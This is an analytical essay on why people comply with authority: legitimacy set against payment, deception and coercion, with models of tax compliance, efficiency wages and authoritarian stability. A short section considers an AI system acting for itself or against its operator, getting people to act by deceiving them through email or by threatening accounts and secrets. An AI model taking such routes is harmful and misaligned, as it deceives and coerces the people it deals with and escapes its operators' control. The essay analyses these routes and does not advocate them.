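# Legitimacy, Payment, Deception and Coercion as Ways to Get People to Act

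## What legitimacy is, and three other ways to get people to act

In the study of politics and organisations, legitimacy is people's belief that a person or body has a right to direct them, so that they feel they ought to comply. People also act on another party's wishes because they are paid, deceived or afraid of what will happen if they refuse. If rulers and employers could get the same work out of people by these other means, they would have little need of their approval. Sociologists, political scientists and management theorists have argued for a century over whether that is possible, on what scale and for how long. The question now also arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, some of which already ask people to do things that software cannot do itself.

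### One request, made four ways

Suppose a warehouse clerk decides when pallets leave the loading dock, and somebody wants one shipment sent out this afternoon, before the usual checks are complete. Her shift manager can tell her to release it. She may think it's a bad order, but she believes he has the right to give it. A haulier with no position in the firm can offer her £200 to release it. A stranger can phone her, claim to be the regional director and ask her to release it. Or someone can threaten her by mentioning that he knows where her son goes to school.

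The pallets leave the dock in all four cases, but the asker depends on something different each time. The manager depends only on the clerk's acceptance of his position. The haulier gets *purchased compliance*, which costs him £200 today and will probably cost as much next week. The caller gets *deceived compliance*, which depends on a false belief about who is asking, by what right or for what purpose, and is likely to end when the clerk rings the real director. The man who mentions the school gets *coerced compliance*. He must be able to do the harm, or seem able to, and he can't be sure what the clerk will do once he stops watching.

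The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven made similar distinctions in 1959. According to *French & Raven Power Taxonomy*, a summary of their scheme, reward power depends on the target believing that the other party controls a reward, coercive power on her believing that he controls a punishment, and legitimate power on her believing that he has a right to ask and she has a duty to comply. The list also includes expertise and admiration, but not deception. This may be because each kind of power depends on what the target believes, so a liar can fake any of them by promising money he does not have, bluffing about a threat, or impersonating the manager.

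### Weber's belief and Beetham's objection

Most modern accounts of legitimacy start from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*. He defined *Herrschaft*, translated as "domination", "authority" or "imperative control", as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. It always involves some minimum of willingness, which Weber allowed can come from habit, affection, ideals or a calculation of advantage. But he thought that material interest alone makes an unstable bond between a chief and his staff, and that even custom, affection and ideals together do not make a reliable one. Normally, people also believe that the authority is legitimate. Weber called it "an induction from experience" that every system of authority tries to cultivate this belief, meaning that he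 generalised from history, which is weaker evidence than a test.

He sorted legitimate domination by the kind of claim that people accept:

- Under *legal* (or rational) authority they obey an impersonal set of rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. A tax inspector may demand someone's accounts but not their car keys.
- Under *traditional* authority they obey the person whom custom has placed over them, such as a hereditary chief, and custom binds the chief too.
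- Under *charismatic* authority they obey out of devotion to someone's exceptional qualities. One of Weber's examples is Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism.

Weber added that Smith might have been a very sophisticated swindler. He still classed him as charismatic, because charisma depends on how followers regard their leader. But a charismatic leader has to keep proving himself. A Chinese emperor might have to do public penance after droughts or floods, and could even lose the throne, because these disasters suggested that he lacked the virtue his position required. Weber presented all three types of authority as pure types and expected real cases to mix them.

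He also allowed a large exception. A ruler whose guards share his interests, and whose subjects are helpless, can stop even pretending to have a right to rule those subjects. He still needs some basis for his hold over the guards.

In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy were only a matter of belief, he argued, the powerful could manufacture it through good publicity, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor public relations. Beetham held that power is legitimate because people's beliefs can *justify* it, not because they believe it is legitimate. His example was the British electoral system, whose results had come to match parties' shares of the vote less closely, in a country that believed in representation. On his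 account, the system was losing legitimacy before the public said so, even though nobody's beliefs about the purpose of elections had changed.

He put three conditions in place of the single one, each with its own way of failing. All three are matters of degree.

| Beetham's condition | His name for the failure | What it might look like at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Power follows established rules | Illegitimacy | The manager gives orders that his post does not cover |
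| Beliefs shared by those above and those below justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit | Managers inherit their posts, and nobody on the floor thinks birth a good reason |
| Subordinates expressly consent, through acts such as signing a contract or voting | Delegitimation | The staff walk out |

The condition about shared beliefs is the most detailed. The rules must derive power from a source that people accept, give it to those with suitable qualities, and serve some recognisable general interest. The condition about consent is less demanding than it sounds, because Beetham did not care about motive. A clerk who signs her contract only to pay the rent has still made a commitment, and she and others will treat it as one. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*, a guide that compares the two thinkers, concludes that an assessment based on Beetham's account must look at what people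 do as well as what they think.

Beetham tested power against the standards of the society in question. He left the question of whether a government deserves obedience to philosophers, who test power against standards meant to hold everywhere. *Perceived legitimacy*, or legitimacy for short, is the belief described at the start. *Normative legitimacy* is whether an authority really has the right to direct others, whatever people believe. The two can differ widely. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) points out that governments often use their legitimacy to win support for morally dubious laws. The paper also separates the sense of obligation from the compliance that may follow it, since a person can feel obliged to pay a tax and not pay it, or pay it without feeling obliged.

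To explain why people act, we have to start with the belief, because the clerk acts on what she believes. The caller who poses as the regional director has full perceived legitimacy for about ten minutes. Beetham's conditions better explain what happens next. The caller's authority follows no rule and, unlike the manager's, will not survive a check. The conditions also give us reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether they feel obliged to obey, such as those associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler. Beetham thought this was the wrong place to look, since the belief may lag behind the facts that support it.

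### How the four means mix

In 1961 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni classified organisations by the kind of power they use and the attitude their members take towards it. Coercive power, which includes the possible use of physical force, goes with *alienated* involvement, as in a prison. Remunerative power, meaning pay and other material rewards, goes with *calculating* involvement, as in a factory. Normative power, which works through shared values and esteem, goes with *moral* or committed involvement, as in a church. Etzioni expected an organisation to work less well when the power and the involvement don't match. For example, a school that runs on threats should get worse work from teachers and pupils who came for other reasons. Some organisations combine two or all three kinds of power, as Etzioni recognised, and few rely on only one.

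*Alienation matters*, a test of the theory among 172 hospital workers, found that the three attitudes were statistically distinct. They were also related differently to how fairly workers thought the hospital shared out rewards and made decisions. The sample is small and the measures are questionnaire scales. Still, the study shows that all three attitudes can occur in one workplace where everybody draws a wage, so knowing the type of organisation is not enough to tell why a particular employee does what she is told.

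A wage is an unusual kind of payment. The haulier's £200 buys the release of one shipment, but the clerk's salary buys her readiness to take orders that nobody has thought of yet. Weber noticed this when he wrote that an employer has real authority over a worker, even though that authority began in a free contract. He contrasted it with the power of a big bank that can dictate terms to smaller ones. The bank has authority over them only if it issues orders and can expect obedience whatever the orders contain.

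Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, examined the limits of that readiness in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). *Chester Barnard revisited* (Walsh and Brady, 2019) sets out his theory from the book and his later letters. Barnard held that the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority, and he noted "how generally orders are disobeyed" even in the best organisations. Organisations can still coordinate people because each employee has a *zone of indifference*, a range of orders that she accepts without question. The clerk will load the blue lorry before the red one if told to, but she may hesitate if told to skip the checks. An order to forge a customs form is probably outside the zone altogether, and her salary will not change that. Barnard advised executives to explain any order that seems to go against the organisation's purpose, because otherwise people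 are likely to carry it out badly or not at all.

In 1961 Barnard told an interviewer, William Wolf, that his book dealt too much with authority and too little with responsibility, and that almost everything in working life depends on moral commitments that nothing enforces. *Barnard's Regret*, an article on this change of mind, proposes replacing self-interested indifference with "ethical acceptance". Indifference can explain why the clerk does not object to loading the blue lorry first, but not why she would walk across the yard to tell the driver that one of the pallets is cracked.

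### Compliance, cooperation and time

The word "obedience" covers both compliance and cooperation, and that walk across the yard shows the difference. *Compliance* is doing what somebody asks, for any reason. *Cooperation* is compliance plus effort, care and information that nobody could easily check or enforce. The haulier, the impostor and the man at the school gate all got compliance, but none of them is likely to hear about the cracked pallet.

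Beetham's main reply to writers who think that power needs only resources and organisation was that power can persist without legitimacy, but people then perform poorly. A teacher whose pupils see no value in school spends the lesson keeping order. Workers who reject a regime work to rule, feign incompetence and pilfer. His example was the failed economic reforms of communist Eastern Europe, where governments lacked the standing to ask for short-term sacrifices. The case is suggestive but hard to read as proof, because by Beetham's own account each failed reform further weakened the government's legitimacy, so cause and effect ran both ways.

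He also named two situations in which legitimacy does not matter to the powerful. One is work in which quality is unimportant and replacements are plentiful. He thought this described early factory labour and most historical slavery. The other is a relationship so distant that the powerful ask for almost nothing, as with a peasant who owed duties to a local lord and had no dealings with the central state. Given these exceptions, whether power needs legitimacy depends on how much of the job an overseer can see and how easily he can replace the person doing it.

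How long the job lasts also matters. A *single act*, such as releasing a shipment, takes minutes to days. *Continuing service* runs for weeks or months; the clerk might cover the dock through the Christmas season. *Lasting cooperation* goes on for years or longer, as when she runs the dock for a decade, trains her successors and reports what is going wrong. Weber's claim about the instability of material interest concerns how systems of authority endure. He accepted that interest alone can be decisive in exceptional, temporary cases, so his claim doesn't imply that a one-time bribe will fail. To move a pallet, the clerk has to believe a lie only for the length of a telephone call, but to keep her at work for ten years, she would have to go on believing it despite anything she heard from other people in that time. The political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of "contingent consent", compliance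 that people give on condition that the authority and other citizens also act fairly, also applies to the longer timescales, because people need time to see how others behave.

### An actor that is not human

Weber and Beetham wrote about people directing other people. An AI system that asked the clerk for the shipment on its own behalf would do poorly on Beetham's conditions. It holds no office of its own, so no established rule gives its orders force, and no accepted account explains where its authority comes from or what common interest it serves. Suitable qualities might be the easiest condition to grant, if it ran the warehouse well, but competence does not give it a right to command. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, argues that a government can keep its promises, treat people fairly and deliver services and still lack legitimacy, because people must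 also accept the justification for its holding power. An AI system that always paid on time would likewise still need people to accept a justification for its authority.

Beetham also asks for beliefs shared by those who hold power and those subject to it, and it is doubtful whether a machine belongs to the community that holds them, or holds beliefs in the relevant sense at all. Consent raises a similar problem, because in his account an agreement creates obligations on both sides, and it is unclear what would hold a machine to its side. None of this is permanent. Beetham stressed that societies have differed widely over what qualifies a person to hold power, and that birth and sex lost much of their force as qualifications when beliefs changed. People have also long obeyed gods and corporations, which have no bodies either, though priests and managers spoke for them.

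The lack of a body matters most for coercion. Software can threaten whatever it reaches through a network, such as accounts, records or secrets, but to use physical force it needs machinery it can control or people willing to act for it. Those people need a reason to obey, as Weber remarked of the ruler's guards.

A machine can get people to act with much less difficulty when it acts on behalf of someone who already has legitimacy. Under legal authority, people obey the rules and the office, so a clerk who follows the dispatch screen is obeying her employer, whether or not she has any view about the screen. The firm gives the machine this legitimacy and can withdraw it. An AI system acting for itself, or against the firm's wishes, would have to win acceptance on its own, or else pay, threaten or deceive people. Deception may well be the easiest way to get someone to do a single act, since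 a clerk who reads an email cannot see who wrote it.

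## Theory: what consent, pay and force each have to cover

Someone who cared only about her own money would have little reason to pay tax. Her payment makes no visible difference to the roads and hospitals she uses, and she can use them without paying, as a free rider. Governments punish people who refuse to pay, but Levi (1997) argues in *Consent, Dissent and Patriotism* that citizens of democracies pay taxes and serve in armies much more than coercion can explain. Together with economists' models of pay and an old argument about the limits of force, her account of why they do so gives a rough idea of what each way of getting people to act requires.

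### Paying tax because others pay

Levi calls most tax payment *quasi-voluntary compliance*. *Citizen Compliance*, a paper that draws on her 1988 account of taxation, quotes her as calling it "voluntary because taxpayers choose to pay". It is only quasi-voluntary because the state coerces the non-payers it catches. In her account, rulers want as much revenue as they can get, and they bargain with taxpayers because forcing everyone to pay is expensive.

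People make that choice through *contingent consent*, which means it depends on how fairly officials and other citizens behave. Levi developed the idea by studying wartime recruitment, where French-speaking Canadians volunteered far less readily than English-speaking ones. In her later chapter on trustworthy government, she uses "quasi-voluntary" for acts the law requires and "contingent consent" for acts people volunteer for. Both depend on a government that keeps its promises, follows fair procedures, and is able and willing to punish free riders.

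Levi also connects people's beliefs about a government with how much enforcement they need. Someone who thinks it neither trustworthy nor legitimate complies only under coercion. Someone who thinks it trustworthy complies if it will make free riders comply too. Someone who thinks it both trustworthy and legitimate needs neither coercion nor assurance about others. Levi admits that it would be overwhelmingly difficult to vary these beliefs and watch what people do, so nobody has directly tested this hypothesis.

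An invented example shows why the mix of such people matters. Suppose a town has 100 taxpayers. Twenty always pay, 60 pay if at least 70 others do, and 20 pay only if somebody forces them. Without enforcement, 80 people pay. Each of the 60 sees 79 others paying, so none has a reason to stop.

Then a scandal permanently turns some of the 60 against the government, and they stop paying. If nine stop, 71 people still pay, so each remaining conditional payer has 70 others paying, just enough to keep them paying. If ten stop, each has only 69, so the remaining 50 conditional payers stop too, and only the 20 who always pay are left.

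If the town had forced the last 20 to pay before the scandal broke, all 100 would have been paying. It could then have lost 29 of the conditional payers and kept the rest, but if 30 had stopped, the rest would have stopped too. The penalties would have threatened 20 people, but they would also have supported the consent of the 60 conditional payers, who could see that nobody was taking advantage of them. Levi has this effect in mind when she counts the punishment of free riders as a mark of trustworthy government.

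Restoring widespread payment is harder than maintaining it. Once only 20 people pay, the town must get 50 of the 60 paying at the same time before the other ten will join voluntarily. If it can force the 20 hold-outs to pay, it still needs 30 of the 60. A government could therefore lose its taxpayers over one scandal and fail to win them back with a year of good behavior, because each is waiting for the others to pay.

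The collapse is sudden partly because all 60 people have the same threshold. If their thresholds differed, the loss of one person might change nothing or might set off a long chain of departures, depending on who left. Real taxpayers also have to guess how many others are paying honestly, so a government that boasts about how many cheats it has caught may leave honest people thinking that cheating is common.

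Bergman found something like these two stable outcomes when he compared Argentina and Chile, which he treats as otherwise similar societies. Many Argentines evade tax, while most Chileans comply. He concludes that strict laws alone can't reverse free riding, because the success of enforcement depends on what most people are already doing. Two countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and Bergman traces the gap to different traditions of the rule of law, which could affect both enforcement and people's expectations.

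Levi argues that good services alone don't earn a government legitimacy, although the sociologist Michael Hechter has asked how far even foreign rulers can win acceptance. Levi's work with John Ahlquist on unions in the United States and Australia suggests that services have a similar limit there. Union members expect higher wages and safer work, and leaders who fail to deliver them won't last. But some dockworkers' unions also asked members to refuse cargo in protest at the Japanese invasion of Manchuria or at apartheid, even though they could lose pay or their jobs, or even go to jail, for doing so. Such requests were more likely to succeed where members voted on officers and contracts and could hold their leaders to account. Good wages alone would not explain that, since members were risking those wages.

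### What a sense of duty saves on punishment

The simplest model of deterrence compares the cost of complying with the punishment that a person expects for refusing. It has no place for duty, but we can extend it by adding a term for how much she would mind failing to do what she thinks she ought to do. She complies if

*c* ≤ *pF* + *d*

where *c* is what compliance costs her, *p* the chance of a penalty if she refuses, *F* the size of the penalty and *d* the felt duty, in the same units as the money.

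If a tax bill is 100 and the penalty for not paying is 400, a person who feels no duty to pay will do so only if she thinks the chance of punishment is at least 25%. If she feels a duty worth 80, the threat has to cover only the remaining 20, and a chance of 5% is enough. The government then needs only a fifth as many inspections. To get people who feel no duty to pay when the chance is 5%, it would have to raise the penalty to 2,000, which many people who owe 100 do not have.

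Duty can also make people less willing to comply. Someone who thinks it wrong to pay for a particular war has a negative *d*, and if *d* is −80, the government needs a 45% chance of catching her. Such resentment makes coercion more expensive than the standard calculation implies.

To apply the model to the 100 taxpayers, suppose the 20 who always pay feel a duty worth at least 100, the 60 feel one worth 80 as long as at least 70 others pay, and the last 20 feel none. Suppose also that an inspection always exposes a cheat, and that the tax office knows which group each person belongs to. To get everyone to pay, the office needs eight inspections a year, three among the 60 and five among the last 20. If the 60 lose their sense of duty, it needs a 25% chance of inspection for 80 people, or 20 inspections. Eight inspections spread evenly over those 80 would give each person a 10% chance of being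 inspected, which is too low to deter any of them. The office therefore needs two and a half times as many inspections just when it has lost the money to pay for them.

Levi, in *The Democratization of Compliance*, a chapter of her 1997 book, concludes that government by consent demands a lot of both sides but is cheaper and less dangerous than government by coercion. The arithmetic supports "cheaper" only if *d* is large for enough people, and we can't use it to work out whether that is so. *Voluntary Tax Compliance*, a review chapter, finds that people who trust the government more are generally more willing to pay taxes. That fits a duty that depends on how the government behaves, but people who are willing to pay for other reasons may also be more inclined to trust the government.

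The formula does not require the duty to have a sound basis, so the caller who posed as the regional director got the full value of *d* without being entitled to it.

### The cost of effort that nobody can see

Employers punish workers by dismissing them and rarely by fining them. The threat of dismissal deters only workers whose jobs are worth keeping. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) calculated how much better a job must be than the alternatives for a worker who cares only about pay and effort to choose to work.

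Their worker either makes the effort, which costs her *e* a year, or shirks, which costs her nothing. She earns *w* in both cases. Jobs end for unrelated reasons at a rate *b* per year, the employer catches and fires shirkers at a rate *q* per year, and she discounts the future at a rate *r*. Write *N* for the lifetime value of the job to a worker who makes the effort, *S* for its value to a shirker and *U* for the value of being out of the job. Then:

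*rN* = *w* − *e* + *b*(*U* − *N*)

*rS* = *w* + (*b* + *q*)(*U* − *S*)

Each line gives the yearly return on holding the job, which is what she gets this year plus the rate at which she loses the job times the resulting change in value. The shirker saves *e* but loses the job more often.

The lowest wage that works is the one at which *N* and *S* are equal. Subtracting one line from the other at that point leaves *q*(*N* − *U*) = *e*, so the job must be worth *e*/*q* more to her than losing it. This is the deterrence condition again, with dismissal as the penalty and no term for duty. Putting the result back into the first line gives the no-shirking wage:

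*w* ≥ *rU* + *e*(*r* + *b* + *q*)/*q*

The term *rU* is the value of being out of the job, expressed as a yearly income. The rest is the premium that the employer must pay. Part of the premium, *e*, only compensates her for the effort, and the remainder gives her something to lose.

Suppose careful work costs the warehouse clerk the equivalent of £10,000 a year and *r* is 0.05. The table gives the premium in thousands of pounds a year.

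| How long the job lasts on average | How long a shirker lasts before the employer catches her | Premium | Part beyond the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 7 years (*b* = 0.15) | 1 year (*q* = 1) | 12 | 2 |
| Nearly 7 years (*b* = 0.15) | 10 years (*q* = 0.1) | 30 | 20 |
| Nearly 7 years (*b* = 0.15) | 100 years (*q* = 0.01) | 210 | 200 |
| 1 month (*b* = 12) | 1 year (*q* = 1) | 130.5 | 120.5 |
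| 1 month (*b* = 12) | 1 day (*q* = 365) | 10.3 | 0.3 |

The figure jumps to 130.5 because the employer will be gone in a month and, as Shapiro and Stiglitz remark, somebody who will have to leave anyway might as well cheat. The employer is no worse at catching shirkers than in the top row, and in both rows the job must be worth £10,000 more to the clerk than losing it. An employer who will be around for years can pay that out at £2,000 a year, but one who will be gone in a month has to pay it all within the month. The clerk would then need nearly £10,900 above the value of being out of the job, in return for a month of effort that costs her about £830.

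An employer could try to save money by asking the worker for a deposit that she forfeits if she shirks. But many workers don't have the money. Worse, if outsiders can't see how hard she worked, the employer can falsely accuse her of shirking and keep the deposit. Promising her a rise next year has the same flaw, because the employer can sack her just before it is due. A good reputation would restrain him to some extent, but a new employer doesn't have one yet.

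No court will enforce a promise of continued employment in return for good work, so MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) argue that each side must find the agreement worth keeping and must know that the other does. Akerlof and Katz find that in a range of simplified cases, where workers post no explicit deposit, a firm does better to pay a premium than to tolerate shirking early in the contract. The short-lived employer therefore lacks both of the cheaper substitutes for a high wage, but it can get one of them through a temp agency. A temporary worker who shirks on a month's assignment may lose later assignments from the agency, and that threat carries some weight if the agency has been around for twenty years.

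The premium also depends on how easily a dismissed worker could find another job. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that if everybody could find an equally good job immediately, no wage would stop shirking. Higher unemployment makes dismissal a stronger deterrent, so a lower wage is enough. With the clerk's figures, *q* at 1 and no unemployment benefit, the wage that prevents shirking across the whole market falls from £40,500 at 5% unemployment to £25,500 at 10%.

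In their model, workers are identical, have no professional pride and gain nothing from a good record, and shirkers produce nothing. These assumptions probably exaggerate the wage real employers have to pay. An employer who can tolerate half-hearted work may accept it rather than pay that wage.

We can make the same addition as before to see what duty would be worth. If shirking bothers the clerk as much as losing £8,000 a year would, she gains only £2,000 a year by it. The premium in the second row then falls from £30,000 to £14,000, and the premium for the month-long job with yearly detection falls from £130,500 to £34,100. A sense of duty saves the employer most when the employer sees little of the work or the employment is short.

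### Paying on delivery

All of these calculations depend on the assumption, which Shapiro and Stiglitz state, that the employer can't tell from the results whether a particular worker made an effort. In some jobs he can. The haulier who offers the warehouse clerk £200 doesn't need to give her a long-term job, because he can wait until the lorry has left the dock and pay her only if she did her part.

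Lecture notes from Reed College treat this as the limiting case in which *q* is infinite. Employers fire a shirker instantly, so they no longer need to pay a premium to discourage shirking. Pay still has to cover the worker's effort and whatever else she could have done with the time. Whether the employer will exist next month makes no difference, as the last row of the table nearly shows.

Payment on delivery moves the problem of trust to the worker, who does the job before she is paid. She may ask for half in advance, or for a third party to hold the payment until the job is done. The third party has to be able to tell when that is, so the arrangement suits tasks with an obvious result, such as moving a pallet or taking a photograph. It is harder to use for work such as exercising good judgement over a year, which isn't delivered at any one moment.

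In the model, cooperation beyond compliance has a *q* close to zero, and the premium grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. The haulier can pay £200 to get the lorry to leave, but almost no sum would make it worth the clerk's while, on pay and dismissal alone, to mention a cracked pallet that the haulier would never have found out about. People often do mention cracked pallets, so something missing from the model must be motivating them. It could be a belief that the firm has a right to their help, but it could equally be pride, habit or friendship with the driver.

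### Hume and the ruler's guards

A ruler who uses force depends on guards, and Weber saw that the guards need a reason of their own to obey. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily the few govern the many. Because the governed are always stronger, he concluded that all governments, even military despotisms, rest only on opinion. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

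Suppose, for example, that one enforcer can control 20 people. A population of a million then needs 50,000 enforcers. If they too obey only from fear, they need 2,500 others to control them, who need 125, who need about six. The ruler has to coerce those six alone. A sergeant can control 20 men because he can call for help, but the ruler has nobody to call, so having only six people to control doesn't put him in a stronger position.

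Better surveillance makes the pyramid shorter. If one enforcer can control 100 people, then 100 enforcers can control 10,000, and one person can control those 100 enforcers. The ruler must still give that one person a reason to obey. The argument assumes that enforcers are people who might refuse orders, and automated enforcers might not refuse.

Hume meant two things by "opinion". *Opinion of right* is the belief that someone is entitled to power or property, which is close to what legitimacy means here. *Opinion of interest* is the belief that government brings general advantages and that this one is as good as any other they could easily get. A guard who thinks his ruler is a usurper but expects civil war without him has only the second. Hume thought that opinion of interest makes a government very secure when it prevails among those who hold the force. So his argument proves that the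 last six must believe something, but it leaves open whether they must believe that the ruler has a right to command them.

Hume tried to show that reward and fear can't be the foundation of government. People expect rewards from a ruler only if they already think he is in charge, or soon will be. A ruler's own strength "can reach but a small way", and beyond that people fear him only because of what they believe, or what they suppose others believe.

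### Whether pay, fear or coordination can hold the last six

Pay can sustain a regime even if nobody believes the ruler has a right to rule. Suppose the treasury brings in 60 a year, and the ruler gives each of his six commanders 8 and keeps 12. If the commanders overthrew him and split everything equally, each would get 10, but a plotter who fails loses everything. A commander who cares only about his expected income will join a plot only if he thinks its chance of success is above 80%. If he also feels a sense of duty worth 2 a year to him, even a plot certain to succeed would leave him no better off.

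But the commanders must believe they will get next year's 8. No court can make a dictator keep his word, and once he has found cheaper commanders he may prefer to replace the old ones. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008), the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni uses a simple formal game to explain why sharing power under autocracy is harder than several theories of dictatorship suppose. Those theories hold that a ruler can keep his supporters by sharing power with them or by giving them private rewards on the spot. Immediate payment avoids the need for promises, but the ruler, like the haulier, has to buy loyalty again each time.

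Mutual fear could keep the six commanders loyal more cheaply, even if all of them privately despised the ruler. If each expects the other five to arrest him for disloyalty, he will stay loyal, and he will help arrest others because he fears what would happen if he refused. Fear of this kind is a case of coordination, since each man acts on his forecast of what the rest will do. Hume allowed for it in his remark about what people suppose others believe.

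Coordination therefore gives the best reply to the claim that guards must accept a ruler's right to rule. It needs little money and works even if everyone at the top is afraid, but the expectations it depends on can change in an afternoon. The political scientist Adam Przeworski analysed this weakness in a 1979 paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*. He imagined a ruling group in which change needs a certain number of members to move together, say four of our six. A member who moves with fewer than three others can expect harsh treatment, while one who stays put when four others move also ends up on the losing side. Since neither choice is safe, members may switch sides as soon as they think others will, even if their interests haven't changed.

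The signals that might set this off include a founder's approaching death, an economic crisis or strong pressure from abroad. Przeworski adds a loss of legitimacy, but only if it shows in mass unrest or mass refusal to comply. A private change of mind among the population does not have this effect. Ordinary people's beliefs matter even to commanders who don't share them, because each commander who sees a crowd in the square learns that the other five are now thinking about their position.

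The available records suggest, as Hume thought, that rulers have most to fear from those close to them. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a count of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military and about a third involved open violence. The count doesn't show whether the soldiers who turned against a ruler had stopped believing in his right to rule, had received a better offer or had merely guessed that he was finished. It also leaves out the years when the same soldiers obeyed.

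### Regimes that last because nobody has organised an alternative

Przeworski objects more broadly to the idea that a regime survives because people think it legitimate. In his view, it can last without that belief, even if its subjects dislike it, as long as nobody has organised an alternative that they prefer and could realistically choose.

Przeworski had seen how seriously a government can take the threat of an alternative. In 1965 the Polish authorities let voters at local meetings replace some of the official candidates for village-level councils. An analysis he helped write found no movement against the ruling party. The replacements had almost the same party make-up as the candidates they replaced. The leadership still could not tolerate the experiment, because it allowed an outcome that nobody had decided in advance.

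The Johan Skytte Prize's *Why die for the state?*, an essay on why Levi received that award, describes the Soviet Union and its satellites in the 1960s and 1970s as places where legitimacy did not exist and people thought revolt pointless. It adds that rulers without consent may have to wall people in, watch them and bribe them, and that they never feel secure. This account fits the threshold example, in which a low level of voluntary payment is as stable as a high one but leaves the government with far more to enforce.

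In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), Przeworski takes back his earlier claim that dictators are dictators because they can't win elections. He now thinks some autocracies must have been popular at times, and that theorists who explain their survival only by repression and propaganda ignore what these regimes provide. He notes that average incomes in China have risen sixfold since 1978. But he also maintains that people usually don't see democracy as a possibility, so they hope for a better autocrat. By the counts he cites, mass protest causes only about one in eight breakdowns of authoritarian regimes, though he warns that protests and splits among the rulers often reinforce each other.

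Rising incomes could support a regime in two ways. People may tolerate it only while they are doing well, which is purchased compliance, or they may come to believe that a party that made them richer has earned the right to rule. It would be hard to tell which was happening until a long recession. Gerschewski (2018) argues that autocracies need to offer a persuasive reason for their existence unless they are kleptocracies or tyrannies. That is a large exception, but his argument has some support, since even modern autocrats hold elections and claim to act for the people.

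The opinions that keep a ruler in place can also limit what he may ask for, even when he has no rival. Hume also observed that a sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would find it dangerous to attack individuals.

Przeworski's argument also applies to democracies. His *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* argues that a democracy survives without relying on duty if both the winners and the losers of an election expect to do better by carrying on than by fighting. The losers accept defeat because they may win next time. They make the same calculation as the commanders, with regular elections in place of the ruler's promises. Elections may be more reliable because the losers don't have to take anyone's word for their future share.

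This seems to me to settle part of the dispute about regimes in Przeworski's favour.

A government can outlast its subjects' belief in its right to rule as long as its commanders keep expecting one another to obey. But this explanation holds only if people have nowhere else to go, and few who want something done can rely on that. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's terms, a ruler who controls the borders, the courts and most of the jobs has made *U*, the value of being out, very low. The haulier has no such hold over the clerk, who can turn down his £200, go back to work and be no worse off than she was that morning.

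## Surveys of why people obey, and field trials of fair treatment

A sense of duty to obey can greatly reduce how much an authority needs to punish people, but only if enough people feel it strongly. To find out whether they do, researchers ask people whether they think they ought to obey, how likely they think they are to be caught if they don't, and how often they break the law. The psychologist Tom Tyler began doing this in Chicago in 1984, and researchers have since asked similar questions in New York and across Africa. Some police forces have also tried to strengthen the sense of duty by training officers to treat people fairly, and trials of that training are a stricter test than the surveys.

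### Asking Chicagoans why they obey

Tyler interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, for about 25 minutes each, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of the resulting book, considers the second round the study's great strength. Researchers can't ethically arrange for the police to mistreat people, but by interviewing the same people again they can see whether those who had contact with the police in the meantime have changed their minds. For this part of the study, Tyler counted only people with a personal stake in the contact, which excluded jury service and left 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second. Hamilton warns that results from such small groups most need replication, and that several causal models may fit the same answers.

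Tyler compared three reasons for obeying everyday laws: the risk of punishment, the legitimacy of the authorities, and people's own sense of right and wrong. In *Obeying the Law in America*, he reports that both legitimacy and morality influenced compliance. According to Hamilton, Tyler found that these two dominated people's decisions. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because legal authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals.

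The publisher's description of Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* goes further and claims that people obey the law if they think it's legitimate, "not because they fear punishment". A survey of this kind can't establish that. If everyone in a town thought the chance of a parking fine was 5%, fear of fines wouldn't help predict who parked illegally, because everyone would feel it equally. Yet they might all park illegally if the traffic wardens went on strike. So fear may be a large part of why most Chicagoans obey the law, even if it explains little about why some obey more than others.

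The finding about morality makes it harder to tell what legitimacy adds. A man who would never steal isn't really obeying the law against theft, since he wouldn't steal without it either. Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, takes this point from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer and adds that most studies have failed to separate such people from those who act because the law tells them to. Legitimacy makes a visible difference only when an authority wants people to do something they would not otherwise do, as when the warehouse clerk gets an order she thinks is bad. Laws on copying software, drug use and parking would make better tests than laws on murder, because some Americans see nothing wrong in breaking them, as Tyler notes.

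### How much legitimacy explained in New York

Tyler and a colleague later measured these influences in New York. In the spring and summer of 2001 they posted a questionnaire to registered voters, and 586 people (22%) replied. In the summer of 2002, after the attack on the World Trade Center, they interviewed 1,653 residents by telephone, with a response rate of 64%. People reported how often they obeyed rules such as those on parking, litter, noise, speeding, shoplifting and marijuana. They also said how likely they were to help the police, for instance by reporting a crime or joining a neighbourhood watch.

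The weights in the table are standardised so we can compare them. A weight of 0.22 means that someone one standard deviation above average on legitimacy scores about 0.22 of a standard deviation above average on obedience, other things being equal.

| Survey | What people reported | Weight of legitimacy | Weight of expected punishment | Share of the differences between people that the whole model explained |
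|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Obeying everyday laws | 0.22 | 0.18 | 9% |
| 2002 | Obeying everyday laws | 0.14 | 0.06 | 8% |
| 2001 | Willingness to help the police | 0.30 | No effect found | 14% |
| 2002 | Willingness to help the police | 0.26 | 0.16 | 16% |

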